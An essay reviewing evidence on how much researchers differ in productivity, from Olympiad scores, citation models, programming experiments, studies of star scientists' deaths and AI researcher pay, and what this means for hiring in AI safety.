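Only 22% of contestants took a doctorate in mathematics, so some of the difference could reflect who chose to enter the field. But the draft found almost the same relationship among those who did, and among contestants from the same year who earned their doctorates at the same university. The score therefore seems to provide information beyond where someone earned their doctorate. This is notable because Olympiad problems, unlike research problems, have known solutions, and contestants work alone for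 a few hours without access to the literature.

Daniel and Todd take these results as evidence that predicted output is itself heavy-tailed, since each point multiplies expected citations by a constant. But the maximum score is 42 points, so the best possible forecast is only about six times the worst, and most contestants' forecasts fall well between the two.

Olympiad scores do predict the rarest achievements. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading mathematics departments. But only about nine contestants (0.2%) won a Fields Medal, while nearly 380 (about 8%) won Olympiad gold. Even if all nine were gold medallists, about 98% of gold medallists did not win a Fields Medal.

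In a later working paper, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang extended the comparison to Olympiads in other sciences. Only about 1,000 students a year win medals at these contests, but they receive 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes. They win these prizes at 20 times the rate of graduates from top universities. An employer could reasonably count such a medal in a candidate's favour, but one that considered only medallists would miss the people who win the other 90% of those prizes.

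### What citations measure

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make the most of available knowledge, but their data cannot show that it is an ability. The mathematics would be the same if Q stood for other lasting differences between scientists. They say it remains unknown how Q depends on education, institution, gender and the size of the research community. A scientist who spends their career at a famous university could have a high and stable Q partly because of that affiliation. Cumulative advantage could have the same effect if early recognition leads people to cite everything a scientist writes afterwards.

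The Olympiad data show that circumstances matter a good deal. Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer mathematics publications than those from high-income countries and received 56% fewer citations, or about a third fewer per publication. The scores do not fully measure ability, and the contestants from poorer countries may have had worse training after the contest or fewer colleagues to make their work known. But an employer who ranked candidates by citations would place many contestants from poorer countries below people who had been no better at solving problems as teenagers. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that without this gap the whole group would have about 10% more publications and 17% more citations.

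Co-authorship also complicates citation counts. If every author gets full credit, a paper with ten authors and 100 citations adds 1,000 citations to their combined totals. Sinatra and colleagues repeated their analysis with an algorithm that divides credit unequally among co-authors, and the model still worked, though its parameters changed slightly. Leaving out any single collaborator also made little difference to a scientist's Q. However, this doesn't rule out a lasting benefit from working in a strong group, where many good colleagues each contribute a little.

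Citation counts also depend on how fast a field is growing. If the number of papers published each year doubles between the year a paper comes out and the years when it is cited, the average paper will get about twice as many citations as it would in a field of constant size. An employer comparing a candidate from a booming area of machine learning with one from a small, slow-growing area of AI safety theory could easily mistake the resulting gap in citations for a difference in quality.

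Even a perfectly fair citation count would leave the value of the work uncertain, because nobody knows whether a paper with 100 citations is worth ten times as much as one with ten. If value rises in proportion to citations, the top 1% of scientists by Q account for 3.1% of the total value when everyone writes the same number of papers. Their share is 7.9% if value rises with the square of citations, because the most cited papers open up new areas, and 1.8% if it rises only with the square root, because many citations are routine. All three assumptions give the same ranking of scientists and fit the citation data equally well, but they imply different amounts that an organisation should pay to hire the top scientist.

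## Experiments in which many people do the same task

Citation records cannot show how much of a scientist's success comes from funding, colleagues or an early reputation. An experimenter can remove most of these influences by giving many people the same task and recording how long each takes or how well each does. Most of the evidence comes from programming, which is also a large part of technical AI safety work.

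### The origin of the "10x programmer"

In 1966 Grant and Sackman compared two ways of using a computer. Twelve experienced professional programmers each wrote and debugged two programs, one that solved a maze and one that evaluated algebraic expressions. Six debugged the first program at a terminal, while the other six submitted their work and waited two hours for each result. The groups swapped methods for the second program.

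The differences between people were much larger than the difference between the two methods. On one debugging task the slowest programmer took 170 hours and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. Sackman, Erikson and Grant republished the results in 1968 in a more accessible journal, and the ratio became famous as evidence for the "10x programmer", who supposedly does ten times as much work as a colleague.

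Lampson (1967) had already criticised the experimenters for not considering what their numbers meant. *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) describes two mistakes in the 28 to 1 ratio. They had been public since 1981 but were still little known, possibly because the 1968 article left out the raw data. The slowest and the fastest programmer had worked under different conditions, one at a terminal and one with the two-hour wait. Among people working under the same conditions, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve had also written in assembly language, which is much closer to the machine's instructions, instead of the recommended high-level language. Two of those three were the slowest. Without them, the largest ratio on that task was 9.5 to 1.

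Even the corrected ratio compares the best person with the worst, so it grows with the number of people in the experiment. Prechelt therefore suggested comparing the typical member of the slower half with the typical member of the faster half. He collected working times for 614 people from 61 experiments or parts of experiments. Within each group, everyone did the same task under roughly the same conditions. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. The standard deviation was about half the mean.

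A lognormal distribution with a sigma of 0.47 gives almost exactly these figures. The typical ratio between the slowest and the fastest person is then about 3 in a group of six, 5 in a group of twelve, 11 in a group of 100 and 21 in a group of 1,000. This growth with group size helps to explain why McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls the tenfold difference one of the most replicated results in software engineering research, while Prechelt calls the legend misleading. However, an employer rarely chooses between the best and the worst of 100 candidates. The fastest of the 100 would typically work about three times as fast as the median candidate, but only 13% faster than the second fastest.

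*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) uses data on people who took between 3.8 and 63 hours to write the same program in Java. The 90th percentile of these times was 3.7 times the median, which shows how much longer a slow programmer took than a typical one. The article concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, but the fastest programmers need not be as far ahead of the median as the slow ones are behind it.

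Prechelt's data probably understate the differences among working programmers, because most participants were computer science students with similar training and some saved time by handing in worse programs. Working times differed little in code reviews, where people search for defects and can stop whenever they like, but the number of defects they found may have differed more.

### How much of the difference lasts

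A programmer who finishes first may have had a good day or happened to know the right trick. Separating such luck from lasting ability requires giving the same people several tasks. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has done this on a large scale through a course in which every participant writes the same ten programs. The university's *Inferring Causality with Data from Personal Software Process* (2018) reports that 3,140 developers had written 31,140 programs.

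Bill Nichols, a researcher at the institute, used these data in 2019 to challenge the idea of the 10x programmer. In *Programmer Moneyball*, on the technology site Slashdot, a reader summarised his article as saying that much of the variation comes from a few very slow programmers and from large day-to-day changes in the same person's productivity.

In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen analysed the 494 programmers in Nichols's study who had completed all ten programs in C. The programs took them three to seven hours each on average. He defined productivity as one divided by the time taken and adjusted for the difficulty of each program. Of the remaining variance in the logarithm of productivity, 63% was between people and 37% was within the same person from task to task. The split was nearly the same among twenty experienced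 Norwegian developers who each did the same five tasks.

The table compares these results with Sinatra and colleagues' model of physicists' citations, which separates a lasting personal factor, Q, from the luck of each paper.

| Variance of the logarithm | Between people | Within a person | Top 1%'s share from lasting differences alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 494 programmers, time per program | 0.22 | 0.13 | 3.2% |
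| 20 Norwegian developers, time per task | 0.13 | 0.07 | 2.5% |
| 2,887 physicists, citations per paper | 0.21 | 0.93 | 3.1% |

Lasting differences between the physicists are about as large as those between the 494 programmers. The groups differ mainly in the variation within a person, which is seven times as large for the physicists' citations as for the programmers' working times. The similarity in lasting differences is partly a coincidence, because both studies left out people who dropped out early, and citations and working times measure different things. But the comparison suggests that research can look far more unequal than programming even if researchers differ no more than programmers.

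Because so much of the variation is temporary, the best performers on one task tend to do less well on the next. In the data on the 494 programmers, someone who was four times as productive as the median on one program would on average be about 2.4 times as productive on another. Jørgensen makes a similar correction to the overall spread, but he corrects too much. Across his four datasets, the standard deviation of productivity averaged 55% of the mean, and he reduces this figure by the within-person share of the variance, to 35%. That share should be removed from the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and this gives about 44%.

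Some of the within-person variation is probably not luck either. Each programmer wrote each program only once, so a bad day looks the same in the data as a lasting weakness at one kind of problem. The course also introduced new methods of planning and quality control as it went on, and some people may have adapted to them faster than others.

Performance on a single program has a correlation of about 0.79 with a person's lasting productivity, compared with 0.73 for the citations of five papers in the physicists' model. An employer could therefore learn a lot from a few hours of testing, at least about this kind of work. Years of experience are a much worse guide. Among the 494 programmers, the more experienced were slightly less productive (a correlation of −0.27).

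Jørgensen also found that differences in productivity did not grow consistently with experience, which he takes as evidence against the theory that success leads to more success. This is a fair test of whether good programmers improve faster than others, but it is much weaker evidence about the advantages Merton described, such as fame and better facilities, because an experiment with identical tasks removes them.

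### The best programmers and the worst

Jørgensen's other two datasets covered 100 developers in eastern Europe and 16 who each built the same small web application. Across the four datasets, the most productive fifth of developers would produce about 40% of the output if everyone worked the same hours. For 20 of the 21 tasks, the best-fitting curve was a lognormal distribution or a power law that falls off exponentially at high values. Both have thinner tails than a Pareto distribution.

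Whether finding the best people matters more than avoiding the worst depends on what the employer needs. Suppose three developers would take 20, 40 and 80 hours to build the same application. An employer who needs only one application saves 40 hours by hiring the middle developer instead of the slowest, but only 20 more by hiring the fastest. Over 1,600 hours of work, the three would build 80, 40 and 20 applications. Hiring the middle developer instead of the slowest then adds 20 applications, and hiring the fastest adds another 40. As Jørgensen points out, finding the best people therefore matters more for permanent jobs. Research posts are usually of this kind, provided the organisation has enough useful work for a fast researcher.

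Working times also leave out everyone who fails. Only 15 of the 100 eastern European developers produced an acceptable solution to the hardest of their five tasks. The standard deviation of productivity among those 15 was 15% of the mean, the lowest in any of the datasets. But if the other 85 count as having produced nothing, 15% of the developers did all the work. This is an example of the threshold that Daniel and Todd suggested might exist in parts of AI safety. An organisation facing such a task would gain little by holding out for the fastest person who can do it.

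### Ordinary jobs and workplace records

A 1990 meta-analysis of many occupations by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch found that the standard deviation of output was 19% of the mean in low-complexity jobs and 32% in medium-complexity jobs. Daniel and Todd report that the figure for high-complexity jobs, such as attorney or physician, was about 1.5 times that for medium-complexity jobs, or roughly 48% of the mean. This is close to the figure for programming.

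Someone one standard deviation above average produces 19% more than the average worker in a simple job and 48% more in a complex one, so choosing workers carefully brings a larger gain in complex jobs. The meta-analysis found that output in complex jobs did not follow a bell curve, but did not establish which distribution it followed. With a standard deviation of 48% of the mean, the top 1% of workers would produce about 2.3% of the total output under a bell curve and 3.1% under a lognormal distribution.

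Research may be more complex than the work of an average attorney or physician. If the standard deviation of output rose by another half, to about 72% of the mean, the top 1% under a lognormal distribution would produce a little under 5% of the total. No data support this extrapolation, but it shows that variation in output would have to rise much more steeply with complexity than it does across ordinary jobs before a few people produced most of the output.

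Records from real workplaces can show much greater inequality than experiments do. Jørgensen cites a study of almost 200 programmers who worked on the same software at one company over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and one person completed 8.3%. But not everyone worked on the system full time, so the figures reflect differences in hours as well as productivity. The programmers also did different tasks, and some may have had easier ones.

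### AI safety researchers on the same problems

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared experienced AI safety researchers with an AI system on the same problems. Each problem was to train a small language model out of one kind of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. The 28 researchers had at least one year of experience in technical AI safety, 2.5 years on average, and had each written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven behaviours. Chen and colleagues then ran each idea from three random starting points.

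Three to five tests measured each behaviour. On each test, an idea's score was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so an idea scored zero if there was even one test on which it didn't improve the model. It also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

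At least one human idea scored above zero on four of the seven behaviours. Every human idea for the other three scored zero, although some reduced the bad behaviour but damaged the model's other abilities too much. Much of this apparently extreme inequality comes from the scoring. An idea that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scores zero, but it would score 14% if it closed just 1% of the gap on the third. Two researchers with almost equally good ideas could therefore get very different scores.

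The study also provides little evidence about lasting differences between the researchers. Most of them submitted a single idea, so nobody can tell whether the people with the best scores would do well again. In the programming course, by contrast, every participant had ten chances.

The AI system consisted of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where Kirchner works. The agents shared their results and could keep revising their methods for up to 48 hours. The system's best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours, or 8.6 hours for the behaviours where a human idea had scored above zero.

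Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The system's best method was also the best of roughly 150, while the humans submitted about four ideas per behaviour. Even if all the ideas came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only 1.0. For deception, the best human idea and the system's best method used the same central technique, training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it does without it.

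An employer may care more about what each option costs than about whether the comparison was fair. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour and put the cost of running one agent at about $4 an hour. One researcher's eight hours therefore cost $1,200, while five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computers that trained the models.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether the system would benefit from a human starting point. They gave one human idea to each of 30 new runs and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores. For this kind of problem, an experienced researcher's initial idea seems to have added little, since the system could read the existing literature and test many methods quickly on its own.

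This does not show that an exceptional researcher would add equally little. Chen and colleagues note that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that people at leading AI companies may have better incentives, more resources and more time. But if a machine can try 150 methods in two days, a person who thinks of a good method on the first attempt has less of an advantage where good methods are easy to identify by testing.

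### What a fixed task leaves out

In all these experiments, somebody else had already chosen the problem. Shockley's first step in producing a paper was to think of a good problem. People who believe that researchers differ very widely often point to research taste, which is also a common reason for very high pay. Chen and colleagues expect humans to choose or build the tests that the AI system works on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes important but poorly defined tasks, many of which are hard to supervise. Good results on such tasks are difficult to recognise, so an experimenter could not easily score them either.

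The tasks were also short. The longest task in Jørgensen's datasets took 41 hours on average, while a research project can last years. In a long project, a researcher has to decide when to give up, and a bad decision can waste months. However, Prechelt found no sign that differences between people grew as tasks got longer, although most of his tasks took less than a day.

Researchers would have to differ greatly in the value of the problems they choose for a few of them to produce a large share of the total value. Suppose their lasting productivity on a given problem varies as much as that of the 494 programmers, and the value of the problems they choose is lognormally distributed and independent of their productivity. For the top 1% to produce 10% of the total value, a researcher at the 99th percentile of problem choice would have to choose problems almost nine times as valuable as the median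 researcher's.

We can't tell from experiments with fixed tasks whether the gap is that large. Citation records give some reason for doubt, because Q partly reflects a scientist's choice of topics, and its 99th percentile is only 2.9 times the median. But when a researcher chooses an important problem before anyone else works on it, there may be few people to cite the result.

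## What happens to colleagues when a leading researcher dies, leaves or arrives

A researcher's marginal impact includes spillovers, which are the ways they help or hold back their colleagues' output. In a research organisation, people comment on each other's drafts, share methods and train newcomers. The programming experiments could not measure spillovers because participants worked alone.

Spillovers are difficult to measure because good researchers tend to seek each other out. A famous scientist's co-authors may publish a lot because they learned from the scientist, because they share a well-equipped laboratory, or because they would have published a lot anyway. To separate these explanations, economists look for events that remove a leading scientist for reasons unrelated to the colleagues' prospects, such as a sudden death or a political purge.

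### How a death can serve as an experiment

To estimate how a scientist's death affects colleagues' output, researchers compare those colleagues with the colleagues of similar scientists who did not die, or match the individual collaborators in the same way. They need the comparison group because output also changes with age and from one decade to the next.

*Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) compared the co-authors of leading immunologists who died with the co-authors of matched immunologists who did not. It counted only papers written without those immunologists, weighting each by its journal's impact factor. Before the deaths, both groups of co-authors averaged 8.26 points a year. Afterwards, the co-authors of the immunologists who died averaged 11.25 points and the comparison group averaged 13.94. Output rose in both groups, so the loss is visible only when they are compared, which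 shows that the first group's output was 19% lower. After adjusting for career stage and calendar year, Oettl estimated the loss at 20%.

This method measures what colleagues lose when a scientist dies or leaves. That loss overstates the gain from hiring the scientist instead of the next-best candidate if that candidate would also help colleagues.

### Collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists

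Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, began with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents or prizes. Of these stars, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. On average, they died at 57, having published about 140 papers and worked with 47 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. Together they had 5,267 such co-authors. Azoulay and colleagues matched 5,064 of these co-authors with similar scientists who had worked with a star who did not die.

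After a star's death, collaborators' output, again weighted by journal, fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. Their output of papers written without the star fell by 5.3%. The gap took three to four years to become statistically clear and then showed no sign of closing. A loss caused by grief should have faded. When Azoulay and colleagues assigned random death dates to the comparison group, they found no effect.

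The estimate shrank across revisions of the study. The 2007 draft reported a fall of 8–18% for the co-authors of 137 stars, and the first 2008 version reported 5–10% for the co-authors of 161. The final sample leaves out 136 scientists whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated.

Most of the collaborators had only a slight connection to the star. On average they had written fewer than three papers together, the last of them nine years before the death, so unfinished joint projects cannot explain most of the loss. The fitted coefficients imply the following changes for different kinds of collaborator:

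| Collaborators | Change in their output | Change for all others |
|---|---|---|
| Topics closest to the star's (top quarter) | −17% | −6% |
| Star among the most cited (top quarter) | −11% | −3% |
| Joint paper with the star in the last three years | −10% | −8% |
| Same institution as the star | −5% | −9% |
| Former students or postdocs of the star | −3% | −8% |
| Always in the middle of the author list with the star | +1% | −9% |

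Only the difference by topic is statistically significant at the 5% level, although the differences for highly cited stars and for middle authors come close. (The paper's text gives 12.2% for those with the closest topics, which seems to be the additional loss rather than the total.) In the life sciences, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory, so two middle authors may hardly know each other.

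Azoulay and colleagues conclude that when a star died, collaborators mainly lost a source of ideas. If stars had mattered because they controlled money, the loss should have been greater when the star sat on grant panels or held unusually large grants, but it was not. The researchers could not rule out that stars helped collaborators through other kinds of influence, such as influence over journal editors.

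The 5% loss is larger than it sounds because it applies to 47 people. Together they lost as much as 2.5 average collaborators produce, in papers the star did not help to write. The stars had published only about a fifth more papers per career year than their collaborators, so by this measure their effect on others may have exceeded their own output. The total counts a lost paper more than once if several collaborators would have written it together, which makes it too high. It also omits the star's current students and colleagues outside medical schools.

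The star's employer would have received little of this benefit. Only 12% of the collaborators worked at the star's institution, so if they lost as much as the others, their combined loss was about 0.3 of an average collaborator's output. A funder who cares about the whole field therefore has more reason than the employer to pay for a star's spillovers.

### Helpful scientists and productive ones

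A highly cited scientist may be of little use to colleagues. To test this, Oettl classified 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008 by how productive and how helpful they were. Productive scientists had been in the top 5% for both citations and journal-weighted papers in at least one year. Helpful scientists had at some point been in the top 20% for the number of times other authors thanked them in *The Journal of Immunology*. Thirty-five were both productive and helpful, 17 were only productive, 28 were only helpful and 69 were neither.

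When scientists who were both productive and helpful died, their co-authors lost 16% more of their output than co-authors of scientists who were neither. For scientists who were only helpful, the figure was 14%. For those who were only productive, Oettl found no significant difference, and in a separate analysis of this group, co-authors' output rose by 12% after the death. Oettl suggests that these deaths may have freed up co-authors' time. The losses were in the quality of co-authors' papers, as measured by journals and citations, not in the number of papers.

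How much co-authors lost also depended on the kind of help the scientist who died had given. They lost most when others had thanked the scientist for advice and criticism. They lost less when the scientist had supplied materials such as antibodies, which they could eventually get elsewhere, and Oettl found no clear loss when the scientist had given routine technical assistance.

The result for scientists who were only productive is the least secure, because it rests on just 17 people. Oettl's significance tests also treat each pair of scientist and co-author as a separate case, although all the co-authors of one scientist experience the same death, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of the results. The most helpful scientists could also have been the most eminent, since people may thank a powerful colleague out of politeness. Scientists who were both productive and helpful had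 received more than twice as many citations as those who were only productive. But those who were only helpful had fewer than half as many citations as those who were only productive, and the deaths of the helpful scientists did more damage.

This gives employers a reason to ask referees how much a candidate has improved other people's work, since a publication list is a poor guide to it. Among immunologists in 1995, the correlation between citations and acknowledgments was only 0.17.

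### Department colleagues and students in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. Within two years the universities had dismissed about 14% of their physicists, 13% of their chemists and 18% of their mathematicians. The dismissed included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost nobody, while Göttingen lost 40% of its physicists and almost 60% of its mathematicians but none of its chemists.

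Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used these differences to study the scientists who remained. He followed every physicist, chemist and mathematician at the German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those whose departments had lost many colleagues, or even outstanding ones, did not do measurably worse than those whose departments had lost nobody.

In an earlier draft with the same title, Waldinger (2009) also looked at co-authors, wherever they worked. Losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and losing a better one reduced it by more. The published version's abstract includes only the finding about departments, so the co-author figures deserve somewhat less weight.

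These two findings are consistent because department colleagues rarely worked together. Only about 4% of physics papers had two authors on the faculty of the same university. Scientists often discussed their work by letter with colleagues elsewhere, so modern communication cannot explain why proximity mattered so little. Azoulay and colleagues likewise found that collaborators at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere. But they point out that this comparison mixes several effects. Local colleagues may also have lost the star's help in competing for resources such as laboratory space, while the institution may have acted to offset the loss.

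The German co-authors suffered only if they had published with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years, but the American life scientists suffered even when their last joint paper was much older. One possible reason is that the German data end in 1938, about five years after most of the dismissals. The effect took three to four years to appear clearly in the American data, so a slow loss of ideas would be hard to see in the German data.

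Students were much more dependent on the people around them. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, compared doctoral students in mathematics departments that had lost professors with students in departments that had not. He measured a department's quality by the average citations of its professors. The effects of a rise of one standard deviation in that quality were:

| Outcome for a doctoral student | Change |
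|---|---|
| Publishing the dissertation in a top journal | +13 percentage points |
| Becoming a full professor | +10 percentage points |
| Receiving any citations over a lifetime | +16 percentage points |
| Number of citations over a lifetime | +6.3 (the average was about 11) |

According to Times Higher Education, the students whose careers suffered most had been supervised by highly cited professors. A student may have nobody else to learn from, whereas an established professor already has collaborators elsewhere. This may also be why the American stars' former trainees lost no more than other collaborators, since they already held faculty posts when the stars died. Leading researchers may therefore help colleagues most by supervising junior staff, which matters in AI safety because experienced supervisors are scarce.

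### When a leading researcher arrives

Hiring a star need not have the opposite effect of losing one. In *Why Stars Matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl studied university departments that hired a star and found no increase in the overall productivity of existing staff. Colleagues in related areas became more productive and those in unrelated areas less. The departments benefited mainly by recruiting better people afterwards, especially at mid-ranked universities.

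Evidence from the hiring of stars is weaker than evidence from sudden deaths, because a university chooses when to hire a star and a department that can attract one may already be improving. Even if the star attracted the better recruits, some of them would otherwise have joined another university, so science gains less than the department does. An AI safety organisation that hires a famous researcher might also receive stronger applications, and the field would benefit most from applicants who would otherwise have worked on something else.

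The chemists who fled Germany seem to have brought such outsiders in. In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patenting in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists, and found that it grew by 31% in the émigrés' fields. The increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés drew into their fields, not from higher productivity among the inventors already working there.

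Skilled newcomers can also displace the people already in a field. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that American mathematicians who worked on the same topics as the newcomers became less productive. They were also more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally successful paper. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much.

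Mathematics departments had a limited number of posts and journals had a limited number of pages, so a newcomer who took a post kept somebody else out of it, however good the newcomer was. Patents have no such limit, and companies can hire more chemists when a promising field opens up. The effect of a star's arrival in AI safety will therefore depend partly on whether funders spend more in response. If the budget is fixed, the star's new group may grow at the expense of other groups, and its marginal impact is then the difference between its work and the work those groups would have done with the money.

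### When a star keeps others out

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a quip that originated with the physicist Max Planck. It compared the research areas of eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar areas whose stars were still alive. After a star's death, the star's collaborators published fewer papers in the area, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more. The working-paper version, which covered 452 stars, put this increase at 8.6%.

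The outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and they drew on different earlier research. Many of the outsiders were new to the area. The most likely explanation is that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star, or had expected little support from a community that shared the star's views. This could happen even if the star did nothing to exclude them. If the star has already written the important papers on one approach and trained many of the people who review new work, a newcomer with a different approach may choose another subject.

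Whether an area produces more papers after a star's death depends on what share of them the star's collaborators had been writing. If collaborators' papers fall by a fifth and outsiders' papers rise by 8.6%, the total, excluding the star's own work, rises only if collaborators had been writing less than 30% of the papers. Even then, science as a whole may not gain, because the outsiders may have abandoned good work in other areas.

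The star's collaborators suffer real losses, but this result means that adding them up overstates what the field loses, because other people partly take the collaborators' place. A star can help 47 collaborators while discouraging an unknown number of people who never became collaborators.

### How ability combines in a team

A star's effect on a joint project depends on whether the strongest or the weakest member of the team determines the result. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019) examined this in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, using 24 million research articles and 3.9 million American patents. They estimated a citation index for each person from their solo work and their work with different partners, then examined how the team members' indices predicted the citations of their joint work.

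Teams did better than people working alone, but the advantage shrank as the gap between the members grew. The lower-cited members predicted the result better than the higher-cited ones. It was typically close to the harmonic mean of the members' indices, which for n people is

n / (1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + ... + 1/qₙ),

where q is each person's index. For two people with indices of 1 and 3, the harmonic mean is 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 2.

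Under this formula, a star adds most to a team that is already strong. If a researcher with an index of 1 gets a partner with an index of 4 instead of 2, the index of their joint work rises by 20%, from 1.33 to 1.6. If the researcher's own index is 4, the same change of partner raises the joint index by 50%, from 2.67 to 4. An organisation with two researchers at 4 and two at 1 would get a total of 5 by pairing equals, but only 3.2 by pairing each 4 with a 1. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that scientists tend to team up with others of similar citation impact.

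The formula describes teams that people chose to form, so an employer who rearranged them might get different results. For example, a famous professor may give a student the less important projects, and the student's low index would then reflect the modest project rather than cause it. The formula also covers only the joint paper. It makes pairing a high-index researcher with a low-index one look wasteful, but the German doctoral students' careers suggest that working under a leading researcher can greatly improve a junior researcher's later work.

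The harmonic mean also limits the value of hiring one outstanding person into an ordinary team. In the model of physicists' citations, the 99th percentile of the personal factor Q was 2.9 times the median. If Q behaved like this index, a scientist at that level paired with a median one would produce work 1.5 times as good as two median scientists would. An organisation might do as well by replacing the weakest member of a project as by adding an outstanding researcher.

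### Small AI safety teams

No published study appears to have applied these methods to people who leave AI safety teams, and the field may be too small for one. Azoulay and colleagues needed 112 deaths and more than 5,000 collaborators to detect an 8% loss. Dedicated AI safety organisations together have about 600 technical staff.

Departures from AI laboratories are also much harder to interpret than sudden deaths. A researcher may resign over a disagreement with the employer that also affects colleagues, some of whom may follow. Professors' moves from universities to AI companies are hard to interpret too, because the professors choose when and where to go. A researcher who changes jobs can still publish and answer former colleagues' questions, so the field may lose little even when the organisation loses a great deal.

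The members of a small safety team nevertheless resemble the collaborators who lost the most output, because they usually work on the same topic as their leader and many are early in their careers. Among the American life scientists, older collaborators lost less, and those more than 25 years past their degree showed no loss. If a leader's nine colleagues each lost 17% of their output, the highest figure in the table above, the team would lose about 1.5 researchers' worth of work in addition to the leader's own.

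For a hiring decision, the comparison with the runner-up matters more. The death of a highly cited star reduced collaborators' output by 11%, and the death of a less cited star reduced it by 3%. Across nine colleagues, that gap equals about 0.7 of an ordinary researcher's annual output. This figure is rough because the difference was only marginally significant and even the less cited stars were in the top 5% of their profession. An ordinary runner-up might help colleagues less than those less cited stars did, and a very helpful one might help them more than the star candidate would.

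None of these estimates includes the effect of deciding what other people work on. The life scientists' collaborators mostly ran their own laboratories and chose their own problems, and more than half had led a major federal grant. In a small AI safety organisation, one person may decide what everybody works on. If that person's judgement makes each project 30% more valuable than it would be under another leader, a team of ten gains as much as it would from three more researchers.

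Physicists' citation records give a rough upper limit for this effect. A scientist at the 99th percentile of Q has about 1.6 times the Q of one at the 90th. If the whole difference came from choosing better problems, and the choice benefited everyone on the team equally, replacing the lower-ranked scientist with the higher-ranked one would raise the value of everyone's work by about 60%. The true gain would be smaller, because Q also reflects how well people carry out their projects and where they work, and because an employer cannot measure it exactly. By this calculation, an organisation still has a much better reason to wait for an exceptional research director than for an exceptional ninth member of the team.

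A leader with poor judgement does damage on the same scale, and in AI safety the mistake may take years to discover because nobody has a direct measure of success. Reliance on one person's agenda can also discourage outsiders from entering the field, as Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found in the life sciences. A researcher with 47 collaborators would have worked with about 8% of the technical staff in the dedicated organisations, and some of those people would probably advise funders or select applicants for fellowships. A newcomer who thought the leader's approach was mistaken could have trouble finding a job or a grant. Funders could reduce this risk while still supporting the leader, for instance by paying for a second group with a different approach and asking people outside the leader's circle to review that group's proposals.

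## What AI companies pay for top researchers, and what the pay shows

A company that offers a researcher a job has to forecast how much that person's work will be worth, and it loses money if the forecast is too high. Pay reflects that forecast, whereas citations record what people went on to achieve. If well-informed companies pay one researcher as much as a hundred others combined, they may know something about ability that publication records and programming experiments don't show. But pay also depends on which companies are bidding, what they are competing for and how many customers they have.

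### The size of the pay gap

*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, contains rough estimates of pay in May 2026. The figure for junior company researchers in the table below comes from another Epoch AI essay, *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

| Researcher | Annual pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | About $50,000 | US National Science Foundation data |
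| Junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic | About $350,000 | Ballpark estimate |
| Most researchers at leading AI companies | About $1 million | Reported pay at OpenAI on the website Levels.fyi |
| Best-paid researchers | Over $30 million | News reports |

The best-paid researchers earn about 30 times as much as most of their colleagues and 600 times as much as a postdoc, but the figure for their pay is the least reliable. Epoch AI calls Meta's $100 million offers to OpenAI researchers "alleged". Such pay packages can also cover several years and consist largely of shares, so they aren't directly comparable with annual pay.

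Part of the 600-fold gap clearly has nothing to do with ability. The companies may attract better graduates on average, but a new PhD earns about seven times as much by joining OpenAI as by taking a postdoc, and that choice doesn't change their ability.

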